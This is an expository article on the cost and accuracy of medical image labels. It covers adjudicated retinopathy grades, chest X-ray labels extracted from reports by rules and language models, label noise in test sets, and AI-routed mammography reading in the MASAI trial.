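Some of these errors can be corrected without a panel. Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many photographs from one camera, so a note to the annotators could prevent repeated mistakes. The panel also found that the official definitions left some cases between grades unclear, and many disagreements disappeared once the three specialists agreed on more precise wording.

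When grading macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina that often accompanies diabetic retinopathy, some specialists counted fatty deposits twice as far from the center as the protocol specified. The panel had to reassess every photograph that might show the condition, and Krause and colleagues excluded the specialists' individual macular edema grades from their analysis. A clear sentence in the guidelines might have prevented this.

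A project can try to settle such questions before it labels anything. *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* describes experts doing this for another eye disease by voting on proposed rules in rounds. They reached consensus on most of the 11 statements and, in an extra round, on every feature except pigment changes.

### Did the adjudicated photographs improve the model?

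Krause and colleagues trained their model on 1,665,151 photographs. Having ophthalmologists relabel all of them would have been too expensive, so the team relied mostly on grades that EyePACS, a US screening network, had already produced in routine work. EyePACS graders had given each eye one grade based on three photographs, and the team copied that grade to all three. The ophthalmologists' grades from the 2016 project covered a smaller part of the collection. The two sources followed different grading procedures, so the model learned to predict each source's grades separately.

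Only the tuning set of 3,737 photographs, 0.22% the size of the training set, received adjudicated labels. At $3 a reading, three initial readings of each tuning photograph would cost about $34,000. Doing the same for the training set would cost $15 million, not counting the cost of any discussion.

Krause and colleagues state that adjudicating this small subset let them significantly improve the model. If that is right, it is an attractive bargain for anyone short of specialists. Their evidence is a comparison of three models on detecting moderate or worse disease:

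| Model | AUC against the specialists' vote | AUC against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 2016 design with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| All changes together | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The first step, from 0.942 to 0.960, comes from using images of 779 by 779 pixels instead of 299 by 299. The second, to 0.986, comes from about 13 times as many photographs, a newer network design, training on five grades instead of yes-or-no questions, and a longer search for good settings. The adjudicated photographs guided that search, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the other changes. The baseline also benefited somewhat from them, because the team used the adjudicated tuning set to decide when to stop its training.

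A direct test would tune the same model twice on the same 3,737 photographs, once with the vote as the label and once with the consensus, and compare the results on the test set. Krause and colleagues did not run this test, and they left the effect of adjudicated *training* labels to future work.

Cleaner labels made some improvements easier to see. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images brought only a slight gain when the team measured against the specialists' vote. Against the consensus, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984, with a narrower margin of error. A microaneurysm covers one pixel or less in the small images and about seven in the large ones, so sharper images help most with the lesions that people overlook. Specialists had labeled 58 of the test set's 125 mild cases healthy by vote, so a model that correctly found them would have scored worse against the vote.

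The effect does not hold at every threshold. For moderate or worse disease, sharper images appeared to help more when measured against the vote (0.026) than against the adjudicated labels (0.018). Still, the mild cases suggest how a small adjudicated set could lead to a better model. A team that tuned on voted labels might have seen little reason to use sharper images and kept the small ones. I find this believable, but it is an inference from the measurements that nobody on the project tested.

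The final model missed 6 of the 210 moderate-or-worse cases, while the specialists' vote missed 25. But the model raised 123 false alarms, compared with 10 for the vote. The team had deliberately set a low threshold, which suits screening. Krause and colleagues suggest having people review the photographs that the model flags, which in this test set would mean 327 photographs instead of 1,813.

### Adjudication without a meeting

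Face-to-face adjudication requires three specialists to be free at the same time. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested a system that lets them work separately. Five panels of three retina specialists each adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, two worked remotely and discussed only the overall grade, and two worked remotely with a rubric that listed individual features of the disease.

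The study weighted disagreements in kappa by the square of their size, so a two-grade difference counts four times as much as a one-grade difference. The remote panels' kappas with the in-person panel were 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. In Krause and colleagues' study, single specialists had scored between 0.80 and 0.91 against their own panel's consensus. The two studies used different photographs, but the comparison suggests that two separate panels agree at least as well as a specialist does with a panel they belong to.

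The rubric saved specialists' time because its panels needed fewer rounds to reach consensus. The gap in scores between the two rubric panels was larger than any difference between the methods, so the scores are not evidence that the rubric made the labels better or worse.

Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, describe the procedure in more detail:

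1. Three specialists label each photograph independently.
2. If they differ on anything, the photograph goes back to one specialist at a time.
3. That specialist reads the earlier comments, writes an explanation, and may change the label.
4. The process ends when all three agree, or after 15 of these reviews, five per person.

In one study, three retina specialists labeled 499 photographs for diabetic retinopathy and three conditions that can resemble it. They agreed immediately on 329 and discussed the other 170. The first round took 1,497 readings. Discussion added between 170 readings, if one review settled every case, and 2,550, if every case reached the limit of 15 reviews. A team that budgets only for first readings could need well over twice the hours it planned.

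A lower cap on rounds keeps the cost predictable. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a similar process for chest X-rays, in which three radiologists stopped after two rounds, or at most nine readings per image, and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. The radiologists did not know who had written each comment, which should make it harder for a senior colleague to win by rank.

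Some large studies save specialists' time by adjudicating only part of the test set. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with 13 regional graders in a national screening program. If the algorithm and the regional grader gave an unadjudicated photograph the same severity grade, that grade became the reference standard. Mistakes they shared on these photographs went uncorrected, so the study probably overstates the accuracy of the algorithm and the graders somewhat.

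### Reusing the discussions

Specialists who adjudicate through written comments leave a record of how they explained hard cases to one another. Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether that record could train cheaper annotators. The researchers sorted the 170 disputed cases by what the specialists had disagreed about, then formed 36 pairs of photographs that shared a cause of disagreement and the same final labels. They used one photograph from each pair in a training exercise and the other in a test.

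Ten eye-care professionals with less training in retinal disease labeled the 36 training photographs. All ten then saw which of their labels differed from the specialists' consensus, and some could also read the specialists' discussion of those cases. Finally, they labeled the 36 test photographs.

In 49% of the cases they reviewed, those who read the discussions said they fully understood the right answer and could explain it to a colleague, compared with 17.5% for the others. They also planned to change how they labeled in 55% of cases, compared with 41% for the others.

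Readers of the discussions became more accurate on only one of the four diseases, a blocked retinal artery, where they gained 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for those who saw only the answers. Their accuracy on diabetic retinopathy stayed at 61%. Even if the discussions had no effect, four independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one statistically significant result nearly one time in five. The test also favored the method, because every test photograph had a close match in the training exercise. The readers also became less confident and rated the test cases as harder, perhaps because they had seen specialists struggle with similar ones.

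Once a panel has finished, showing its discussions to new annotators takes little extra work. But on this evidence, a project should not expect the discussions to turn generalists into substitutes for retina specialists. Schaekermann, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, also used such records to simulate AI assistants that flag ambiguous cases and explain why they are ambiguous. This seemed to help people decide which of the AI's labels to trust.

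Several of the ten annotators commented that they had seen the same signs as the specialists but set the cutoffs between grades differently. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier work that also found doctors ranked cases by severity in much the same order but differed over where one grade ended and the next began. If each doctor's cutoffs are fairly stable, a model can learn them.

### Modeling each doctor separately

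*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used mostly the same photographs as the 2016 project. On the five-grade scale, two doctors gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor regrading a photograph gave the same grade as before 70.7% of the time. Both figures had been around 95% in 2016, when the question was only whether the patient needed a referral.

The usual method combines the doctors' grades for each photograph and trains the model on the result. Guan and colleagues instead gave one network 31 outputs. Thirty each predicted the grades of one ophthalmologist who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last covered all the other doctors together. All 31 shared the part of the network that analyzes the image. Each training photograph adjusted only the outputs of the doctors who had graded it. To grade a new photograph, the model averaged all 31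 predictions.

In a second stage, the team learned how much weight to give the predictions for each doctor. For each photograph, it combined the weighted predictions for doctors who had not graded it, compared the result with the grades from doctors who had, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. This required no new labels. The method can also give more weight to a doctor whose mistakes differ from everyone else's, since including such a doctor improves the average more.

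Guan and colleagues tested the models on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had adjudicated. The model trained on the doctors' average opinion gave the wrong grade 23.83% of the time. Modeling the doctors separately lowered this error rate to 21.86%, and the learned weights lowered it to 20.58%, about 115 fewer wrong grades than with the average opinion. An older statistical method, which estimates each doctor's reliability and corrects the labels before training, lowered the error rate only to 23.74%. Letting the weights vary from one photograph to another did not help.

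A project can use this method only if it records who gave each label, which takes almost no effort during labeling but may be impossible to reconstruct later. It also needs enough labels from each doctor, at least 1,000 in this case.

Training on all five grades instead of yes-or-no labels improved one measure, specificity at 97% sensitivity, more than modeling and weighting the doctors did. The ordinary model's specificity was 63.1% when the team trained it on yes-or-no labels and 79.6% when they trained it on all five grades, even though the test question was still yes or no. Modeling and weighting the doctors then raised it to 82.7%. The doctors had given five-point grades anyway, so the first gain required no extra labeling. This is a good reason to be cautious about simplifying a labeling task to save time.

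Guan and colleagues also give a rule for how much a noisy label is worth. If a label has K possible values and is right with probability q, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other values, the share of a perfect label's information that it carries is

[ln K + q ln q + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(K − 1))] / ln K

They checked this on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels. When only 20% of the labels were right, the formula gave each label 1.9% of the value of a perfect one, so 60,000 of them should be worth about 1,150 perfect labels. In practice, about 1,000 perfect labels matched them.

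A yes-or-no label from a doctor who is right 85% of the time is worth 39% of a perfect label. Three such labels on three different photographs are worth 1.17 perfect labels, while three readings of a single photograph are worth at most one. This agrees with Khetan and colleagues' result for labelers of that accuracy. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are random, and missed microaneurysms rarely are.

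### Publishing the disagreements

Most medical datasets contain only the final labels, so outsiders cannot test other ways of combining the individual annotators' labels. *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both for 446 microscope images of cells. Four pathologists, each with more than ten years of experience, independently drew boxes around the objects they considered important and assigned each to one of 34 categories, producing 14,579 labeled boxes. A senior pathologist with more than 15 years of experience then reviewed every box and settled on a reference standard of 6,402 objects.

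The four pathologists often disagreed about whether there was anything to label. Only 11% of the cells had boxes from all four, while 35% had a box from just one. When they marked the same cell, their boxes overlapped by about two thirds on average.

Si and colleagues compared six ways of combining the four sets of labels. Majority vote chose the right category for 90.3% of objects. The other five, which try to estimate how reliable each source is, scored between 85.5% and 89.6%. This is compatible with Guan and colleagues' result, because their gain came from training a model on each doctor's grades, and the one method they tried that only corrected the labels barely helped. There is also less to learn about individual reliability from four pathologists with similar experience than from a large group of doctors whose skills vary more.

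The comparison covers only objects that a method had already located correctly, so the pathologists' most frequent disagreement, over whether an object was worth marking, did not affect the scores. The senior pathologist also worked from the other four's boxes and may have tended to accept a category that three of them had chosen, which would favor the majority vote. Si and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one expert may bias the reference standard. Having a second senior pathologist label a sample of the images from scratch could show how large that bias is.

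## Chest X-rays: labels extracted from radiologists' reports

Google's 2016 retina project had to pay for its half a million grades. For a chest X-ray, the hospital has usually already paid a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, to write a report. The report is free text, but a model needs a fixed label such as "pneumonia: yes". A program can extract such labels for hundreds of thousands of images at almost no cost, which leaves the radiologists' hours for checking the program and testing the model.

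### Turning a report into labels

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, collected 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, along with the reports. They chose 14 observations to label, including pneumonia, fracture, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding". Their program works in three steps:

1. It searches the report's summary, called the "Impression", for phrases on a long list that radiologists compiled.
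2. It classifies each mention using rules about the grammar of the sentence. The rules look for signs of uncertainty, then for negation, then for further signs of uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the observation positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and otherwise a negative mention makes it negative. An observation that the summary never mentions stays blank.

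The order of the rules affects the label. In "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air that has leaked around the lung), a rule for the word "exclude" would mark pneumothorax as absent, so the program checks for "cannot exclude" first and marks it as uncertain.

One report described a pattern in the lungs that could come from an unusual infection or old scarring, noted old rib fractures, and ruled out effusion and pneumothorax. The program marked lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain, and effusion and pneumothorax as negative.

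To test the program, two radiologists independently labeled 1,000 reports and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Irvin and colleagues scored the program with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of real cases the program found) with precision (the share of its positive answers that were right). The average F1 across the observations was 0.948 for finding mentions, 0.899 for recognizing negation and 0.770 for recognizing uncertainty.

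Uncertain labels were common. The program marked pneumonia as uncertain in 15,658 examinations and positive in only 4,576. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of training on these labels, and the best one depended on the condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For an enlarged heart, treating "uncertain" as a third answer worked best. On the other three conditions they tested, no method was significantly better than the rest.

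Radiologists often write that a finding may be atelectasis or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). When other radiologists read the images, they usually judged these cases to be atelectasis. So "possible" can mean "probably" for one condition and "probably not" for another, and a project needs radiologists to read some of the images to find out which.

### Where the radiologists' time went

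Three radiologists read 200 examinations to make the tuning set, and their majority vote became the label. For the test set, eight radiologists each read the same 500 examinations. The majority vote of five became the reference standard, and the team compared the other three with the model.

These two sets needed 4,600 readings, which would cost $13,800 at the $3 a reading used in earlier examples. The training set of 187,641 examinations needed no new image readings. Reading each examination once would have cost about $563,000.

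The model detected an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion better than each of the three comparison radiologists, but not better than their majority vote. All three radiologists detected atelectasis better than the model.

Irvin and colleagues also scored the program's labels against the five-radiologist panel. On four of the five conditions, the labels did no better than the model trained on them, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct. This can happen when labeling mistakes are scattered enough to cancel out in training. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the panel and the model judged the images alone, while the doctors who wrote the reports may have known the patient's history.

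### What 1,000 expert-labeled reports added

The rules took a lot of effort to write and still missed misspellings and unusual phrasing. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with BERT, a language model. The team trained it first on 190,460 reports labeled by the CheXpert program, then on the 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists. They tested it on 687 expert-labeled reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital.

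| Labeler | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| CheXpert program | 0.743 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 expert-labeled reports | 0.705 |
| BERT trained on 190,460 program-labeled reports | 0.755 |
| BERT trained on both | 0.775 |
| Both, plus reworded copies of the expert-labeled reports | 0.795 |
| The same, starting from a BERT trained on medical text (CheXbert) | 0.798 |
| A radiologist | 0.805 |

Software made the reworded copies by translating each report into German and back, which doubled the expert-labeled set without more work from the radiologists. The last row shows how well two radiologists agreed with each other, and CheXbert agreed with the reference labels about as well.

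A model trained only on the program's labels slightly outperformed the program. For example, it recognized "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of cardiomegaly and classified a finding that "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain. Adding the expert labels raised the score by 0.020. The program's labels helped less when the rest of the method was better. With medical pretraining and reworded copies, expert labels alone reached 0.770, and adding the 190,460 program labels raised that by 0.028. The gain over the CheXpert program was largest for pneumonia, at 0.151, while the scores for two of the 14 observations fell slightly.

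The expert labels were fairly cheap. In *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) timed radiologists at about 40 seconds per report on a similar task with CT scans. At that speed, two readings of 1,000 reports would take about 22 hours and cost about $4,000 at $180 an hour, not counting time for discussion.

Specialists can also write labeling rules instead of individual labels. Smit and colleagues cite a project in which clinicians spent less than eight hours in total writing rules. The resulting training data nearly matched large sets that people had labeled by hand over months or years.

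### Does a report need a radiologist to label it?

Doctors in other specialties have to understand radiology reports, so annotators cheaper than radiologists might be able to label them. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* (2023), Li, Pehrson and colleagues asked six people with different training to label the same 200 reports. The reference standard was any label that at least two of three senior radiologists gave. The score is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

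| Annotator | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 0.77 |
| Radiologist, 2 years | 0.71 |
| Medical student, final year | 0.71 |
| Radiographer, 3 years | 0.65 |
| Physician in another specialty, 7 years | 0.64 |
| Radiographer, 15 years | 0.57 |

The more experienced radiographer (a technician who takes X-rays) scored lowest and took 232 seconds per report, compared with 76 for the junior radiologist. Li and colleagues concluded that general medical knowledge may be more useful here than long experience in a related job.

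The study had only one person of each kind, so it cannot separate the effect of training from individual differences. The student's result is still encouraging because the labeling scheme was much more detailed than CheXpert's, with 63 labels for present findings and 62 for absent ones. A project that wanted to hire students could repeat the test with several of them on 200 reports before committing its budget.

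### Language models as labelers

The rules took months to design and CheXbert needed expert-labeled reports, while a large language model can extract labels from reports using only written instructions. New findings can be added to the instructions without retraining the model.

Early comparisons of language models with CheXbert gave mixed results. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (2025), Abdullah and Kim trained a small language model to label reports and tested it on 687 expert-labeled MIMIC-CXR reports. Its F1 score was 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert program. These scores are not comparable with those above because Smit and colleagues calculated F1 differently. In *CLEAR* (2025), however, a language model working from instructions clearly beat both older labelers, especially on rarer conditions such as fractures, where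 CheXbert had few examples to learn from.

The most thorough head-to-head test used CT reports. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models, a rule-based program and eight radiologists on 2,923 reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The reports followed a template with 14 fields. The rule-based program had an F1 of 0.81, the radiologists 0.92 and the best two language models 0.98.

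Combining rules with a language model did best, at 0.99. This method applied the rules first and used the language model only for the fields where the rules had failed, which happened in 420 reports. The radiologists' labels cost about €1,230 and took 33 hours. Labeling everything with a language model cost €2.60 on average, and the combination cost €0.40, not counting the work of building the software.

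The test is biased toward the combination because Fink and colleagues built their reference standard from the rules' output. Radiologists corrected only the fields that the rules had flagged as failures, so the combination could not lose points on any other field. Fink and colleagues checked 400 of those other fields and found no mistakes, so the bias is probably small for these reports. But rules work far better on templates than on ordinary prose, and Fink and colleagues expect language models to be the better first choice for free text.

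The choice of model also matters. On average, the 22 language models got every field right in 85% of reports, compared with 95% for the radiologists.

### Using a language model to find bad labels

Projects can also use language models to check existing labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The model's labels matched the originals on 96.4% of 439,812 items, leaving about 15,800 disagreements, too many for a small team of specialists to review.

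The radiologists reviewed samples instead. On a general sample of disagreements, they sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases. They also labeled 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch, which could reveal mistakes that both sets of labels shared. Measured against the radiologists' labels, the original labels had an F1 of 93.8%, GPT-5.4's labels had 95.1%, and a majority vote of three language models had 96.0%.

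The overall improvement was small because the original labels were already good. The larger benefit was finding one bad category, lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). The two sets of labels agreed on only 79.4% of reports for this category, with a kappa of 0.309, and the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements. In some cases, the original labeling appeared to count any mention of small lymph nodes as disease.

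Agreement between language models is much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement with a specialist. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven models as labelers of X-ray reports and found that most of the remaining disagreement came from the models using different names for the same finding. The comparison included no expert labels, so it could not measure how many labels were right. Some newer labelers make checking easier. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes models that return the supporting passage from the report with each label, so a reviewer would not have to reread the whole report. These models are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

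### Why extracted labels make poor test answers

When a condition is rare, a test set labeled with 90% accuracy can make a perfect model look poor. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 10,000 patients in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The labeler catches all of them but also marks 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased, adding 900 false cases. A perfect model flags only the 1,000 real cases, so its sensitivity measured against these labels is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. If the labeler wrongly marks only 5% of healthy patients, the model's measured sensitivity is 69%.

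For rare findings, a labeler's false alarms distort measured sensitivity much more than its misses do. Chavoshi and colleagues recommend accounting for this when writing the instructions for a language model. Yamagishi and colleagues told their models to count uncertain findings as present, which could cause this problem if someone used the labels to test a model on a rare condition.

### A report is not the image

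All the labeler scores so far, except Irvin and colleagues' comparison with their panel, measure how well a label matches the text of a report. But the model learns from the image, and the report may not describe everything in it. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* explains that radiologists usually record what matters for the patient's immediate care and may leave out findings that are borderline or need no action. They may also record findings that the image alone would not support, because they know the patient's history.

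*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared labels for 1,000 chest X-rays, with some radiologists labeling the reports and others the images. The two sets of labels matched on whether an X-ray was abnormal with an F1 of only 69%. In 194 cases, the label from the report was "abnormal" but the image reviewers found nothing wrong. Some of the differences came from nipple shadows, clothing, the patient's position or normal variations in anatomy, and a few were mistakes. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) also reports significant disagreement between radiologists who labeled reports and those who labeled images.

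*Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* found almost no gap between labels taken from reports and radiologists' readings of the images. Hand-corrected labels from the original reports matched a three-radiologist vote for 98.4% of 1,344 X-rays, and labels extracted by a program, without correction, matched for 97.0%. In *Caveats*, by contrast, the 194 mismatches alone limit agreement to at most 81%.

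The choice of X-rays may explain much of the difference. Individual readers in the study with the high figure agreed with one another about 95% of the time, which suggests that few of its images were doubtful. *Caveats* mostly used X-rays whose reports mentioned at least one finding, and many of those findings were probably faint.

Some of the gap would also remain if a second radiologist's reading of the images replaced the report labels. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labeled the same 100 chest X-rays, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.99, depending on the label. Assuming that image readers are always right therefore makes report labels look worse than they are.

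*VisualCheXbert* partly corrects for the mismatch between reports and images by training a labeler to predict, from a report's text, what a radiologist would label on the image. Its labels were significantly closer to radiologists' image labels than those of an existing report labeler. The labeler can learn regular differences, such as a phrase that often accompanies a finding the report does not name, but it cannot recover a finding that nothing in the text points to.

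### Datasets in which radiologists read the images

In other projects, radiologists read the training images as well as the test images. VinDr-CXR, which a Vietnamese group published in 2022, has 18,000 chest X-rays. Three radiologists independently labeled each of the 15,000 training images, and five contributed to the consensus label on each of the 3,000 test images. The test set has a sixth of the images but took a quarter of the readings. In the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia dataset, which Shih and colleagues described in 2019, most training images had one radiologist reader each, and each test image had three.

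Both projects gave test images more readers because, as with the retina photographs, a wrong label does more harm in a test set than in a training set. The number of readers per training image is more of a judgment call. VinDr-CXR's 45,000 training readings could have covered three times as many X-rays once each, if the extra X-rays were available. The results on labeling once suggest that this might have trained a better model.

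The RSNA later tried using language models to prepare a test set. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, started with 13,735 examinations and their reports. GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller model matched them to 12 standard labels. The team chose 1,000 examinations, and three of 17 chest radiologists marked the suggested labels for each one "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

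For 619 of the 1,000, most of the radiologists did not fully agree with the suggestions. That figure overstates the errors because the team counted "agree mostly" as disagreement after finding that the radiologists used the two answers inconsistently. It also includes both mistakes by the language models and real differences between report and image.

The final benchmark contains 200 examinations, all chosen from the 381 where at least two radiologists had fully agreed. Producing it took 3,000 readings, which is 15 per examination, or $45 at $3 a reading. Using only agreed cases gives cleaner labels but probably an easier test, because it removes many of the images that radiologists find hard. Wei and colleagues partly offset this by favoring rare conditions and examinations with several findings.

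Wei and colleagues believe that checking suggested labels is faster than labeling from scratch, but they did not time either. They also argue that accuracy should not suffer, since three radiologists verify each image. But the radiologists saw the suggestions before giving their own opinions, which may have made them more likely to agree. Having some radiologists label a sample without suggestions would test both claims.

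### How much detail to buy

*Did You Get What You Paid For?* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compared yes-or-no labels, boxes around the abnormality and exact outlines on 121,356 chest X-rays that radiologists had already outlined in full. The researchers simulated the cheaper labels by converting the outlines into boxes or yes-or-no labels, and added random errors to imitate the output of a program that reads radiologists' reports.

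The table gives the resulting models' average AUC for detecting ten abnormalities. The report-style labels have an F1 of 0.80.

| Training X-rays | Report-style labels | Yes-or-no labels | Boxes | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| 12,000 | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| 30,000 | 0.845 | 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| 60,000 | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
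| 121,000 | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.959 |

Kim and colleagues left the actual prices of these options to later work, but the $3 reading allows a rough estimate. Report-style labels on all 121,000 X-rays did as well as radiologists' yes-or-no labels on 60,000, which would cost about $180,000. For a hospital with only 12,000 X-rays, spending $36,000 on readings would raise the AUC from 0.732 to 0.904, so extracted labels are good value mainly for large archives.

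Improving the program that extracts the labels is also worthwhile. On the full set, raising its F1 from 0.80 to 0.85 raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.941, and further improvement did not raise it more. Training on 60,000 X-rays labeled by the better program gave an AUC of 0.922, nearly as high as training on twice as many labeled by the worse one. CheXbert improved on the CheXpert program by about the same amount, though the two F1 measures are not identical. The expert labels behind that improvement would cost a few thousand dollars.

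These results probably make extracted labels look better than they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they introduced errors at random, while a real program would tend to make the same errors repeatedly.

For detection, boxes were about as good as outlines, so there is little reason to pay for tracing. Outlines matter more when the model has to mark the exact area of an abnormality. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's area matches the radiologist's perfectly and 0 when they do not overlap. With 121,000 X-rays, outlines gave 0.500 and boxes 0.427. Outlines on just 12,000 X-rays gave 0.422, almost the same as boxes on 121,000, so boxes would have to be about ten times as quick to draw to be a better use of annotators' time.

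Mixing outlines with yes-or-no labels worked much better. A model trained on outlines for 6,000 X-rays scored 0.327. Adding outlines for another 24,000 raised the score by about 0.14, while adding only yes-or-no labels for them raised it by 0.12. If a yes-or-no label takes one minute and an outline takes five, the mixed set costs $162,000 and the fully outlined set costs $450,000.

In *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) from Duke University compared six annotation strategies on four datasets. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they included the cost of making each kind of label. They concluded that precise outlines are "virtually never the optimal approach" when the budget is limited.

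Kim and colleagues' figures support this for mixtures of outlines and yes-or-no labels but not for boxes alone. A team planning to mark areas on X-rays could time its annotators on about 50 images with each method, since the best choice depends heavily on how much faster the simpler marks are to make.

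## Choosing which cases a specialist sees

The radiologists who checked the CT-RATE labels had time to review only samples from about 15,800 disagreements. Such a project needs a rule for routing items to its specialists. The best test of routing comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read in the ordinary way or with routing.

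### Two radiologists for every scan

Most European screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, a scan usually goes to consensus or arbitration if the two readers disagree or both suspect cancer. In the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, and either can refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

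A second reading of a screening mammogram seldom changes the result. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,270 extra readings for each additional cancer, or 45 hours of work at the paper's assumed rate of 50 scans an hour.

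### How the MASAI trial routed scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used a commercial program, Transpara, to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Each scan scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and each scan scored 10 went to two. The program also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

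The program also helped with the reading. Radiologists saw the score for every scan. If the score was 8 or higher, they could turn on marks at suspicious spots after first looking at the scan without them. The researchers showed the scores because they expected radiologists to miss less on high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on the others.

A computer assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026)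 adds the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
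| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Routing cut the number of readings by 44%. At 50 scans an hour, the 48,444 readings saved would take about 970 hours, or $174,000 at the $180 an hour used in earlier examples, not counting the price of the software. Only 7.2% of the scans scored 10, so high-risk scans needed 3,800 second readings. Consensus meetings, with two radiologists at each, took slightly more.

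The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new procedure narrowly met that criterion.

Lång and colleagues had earlier broken down the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score:

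| Score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers found. But the table omits cancers that radiologists missed, and a radiologist who knows that a scan has a low score may look at it less closely. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers had. Under the trial's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Many may not have been visible at the time, since in other studies only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

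A score can also work poorly for one type of case even when overall results improve. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance. A smaller Spanish study also found fewer of these cancers with AI support, but a retrospective study did not support the idea that they tend to get low scores.

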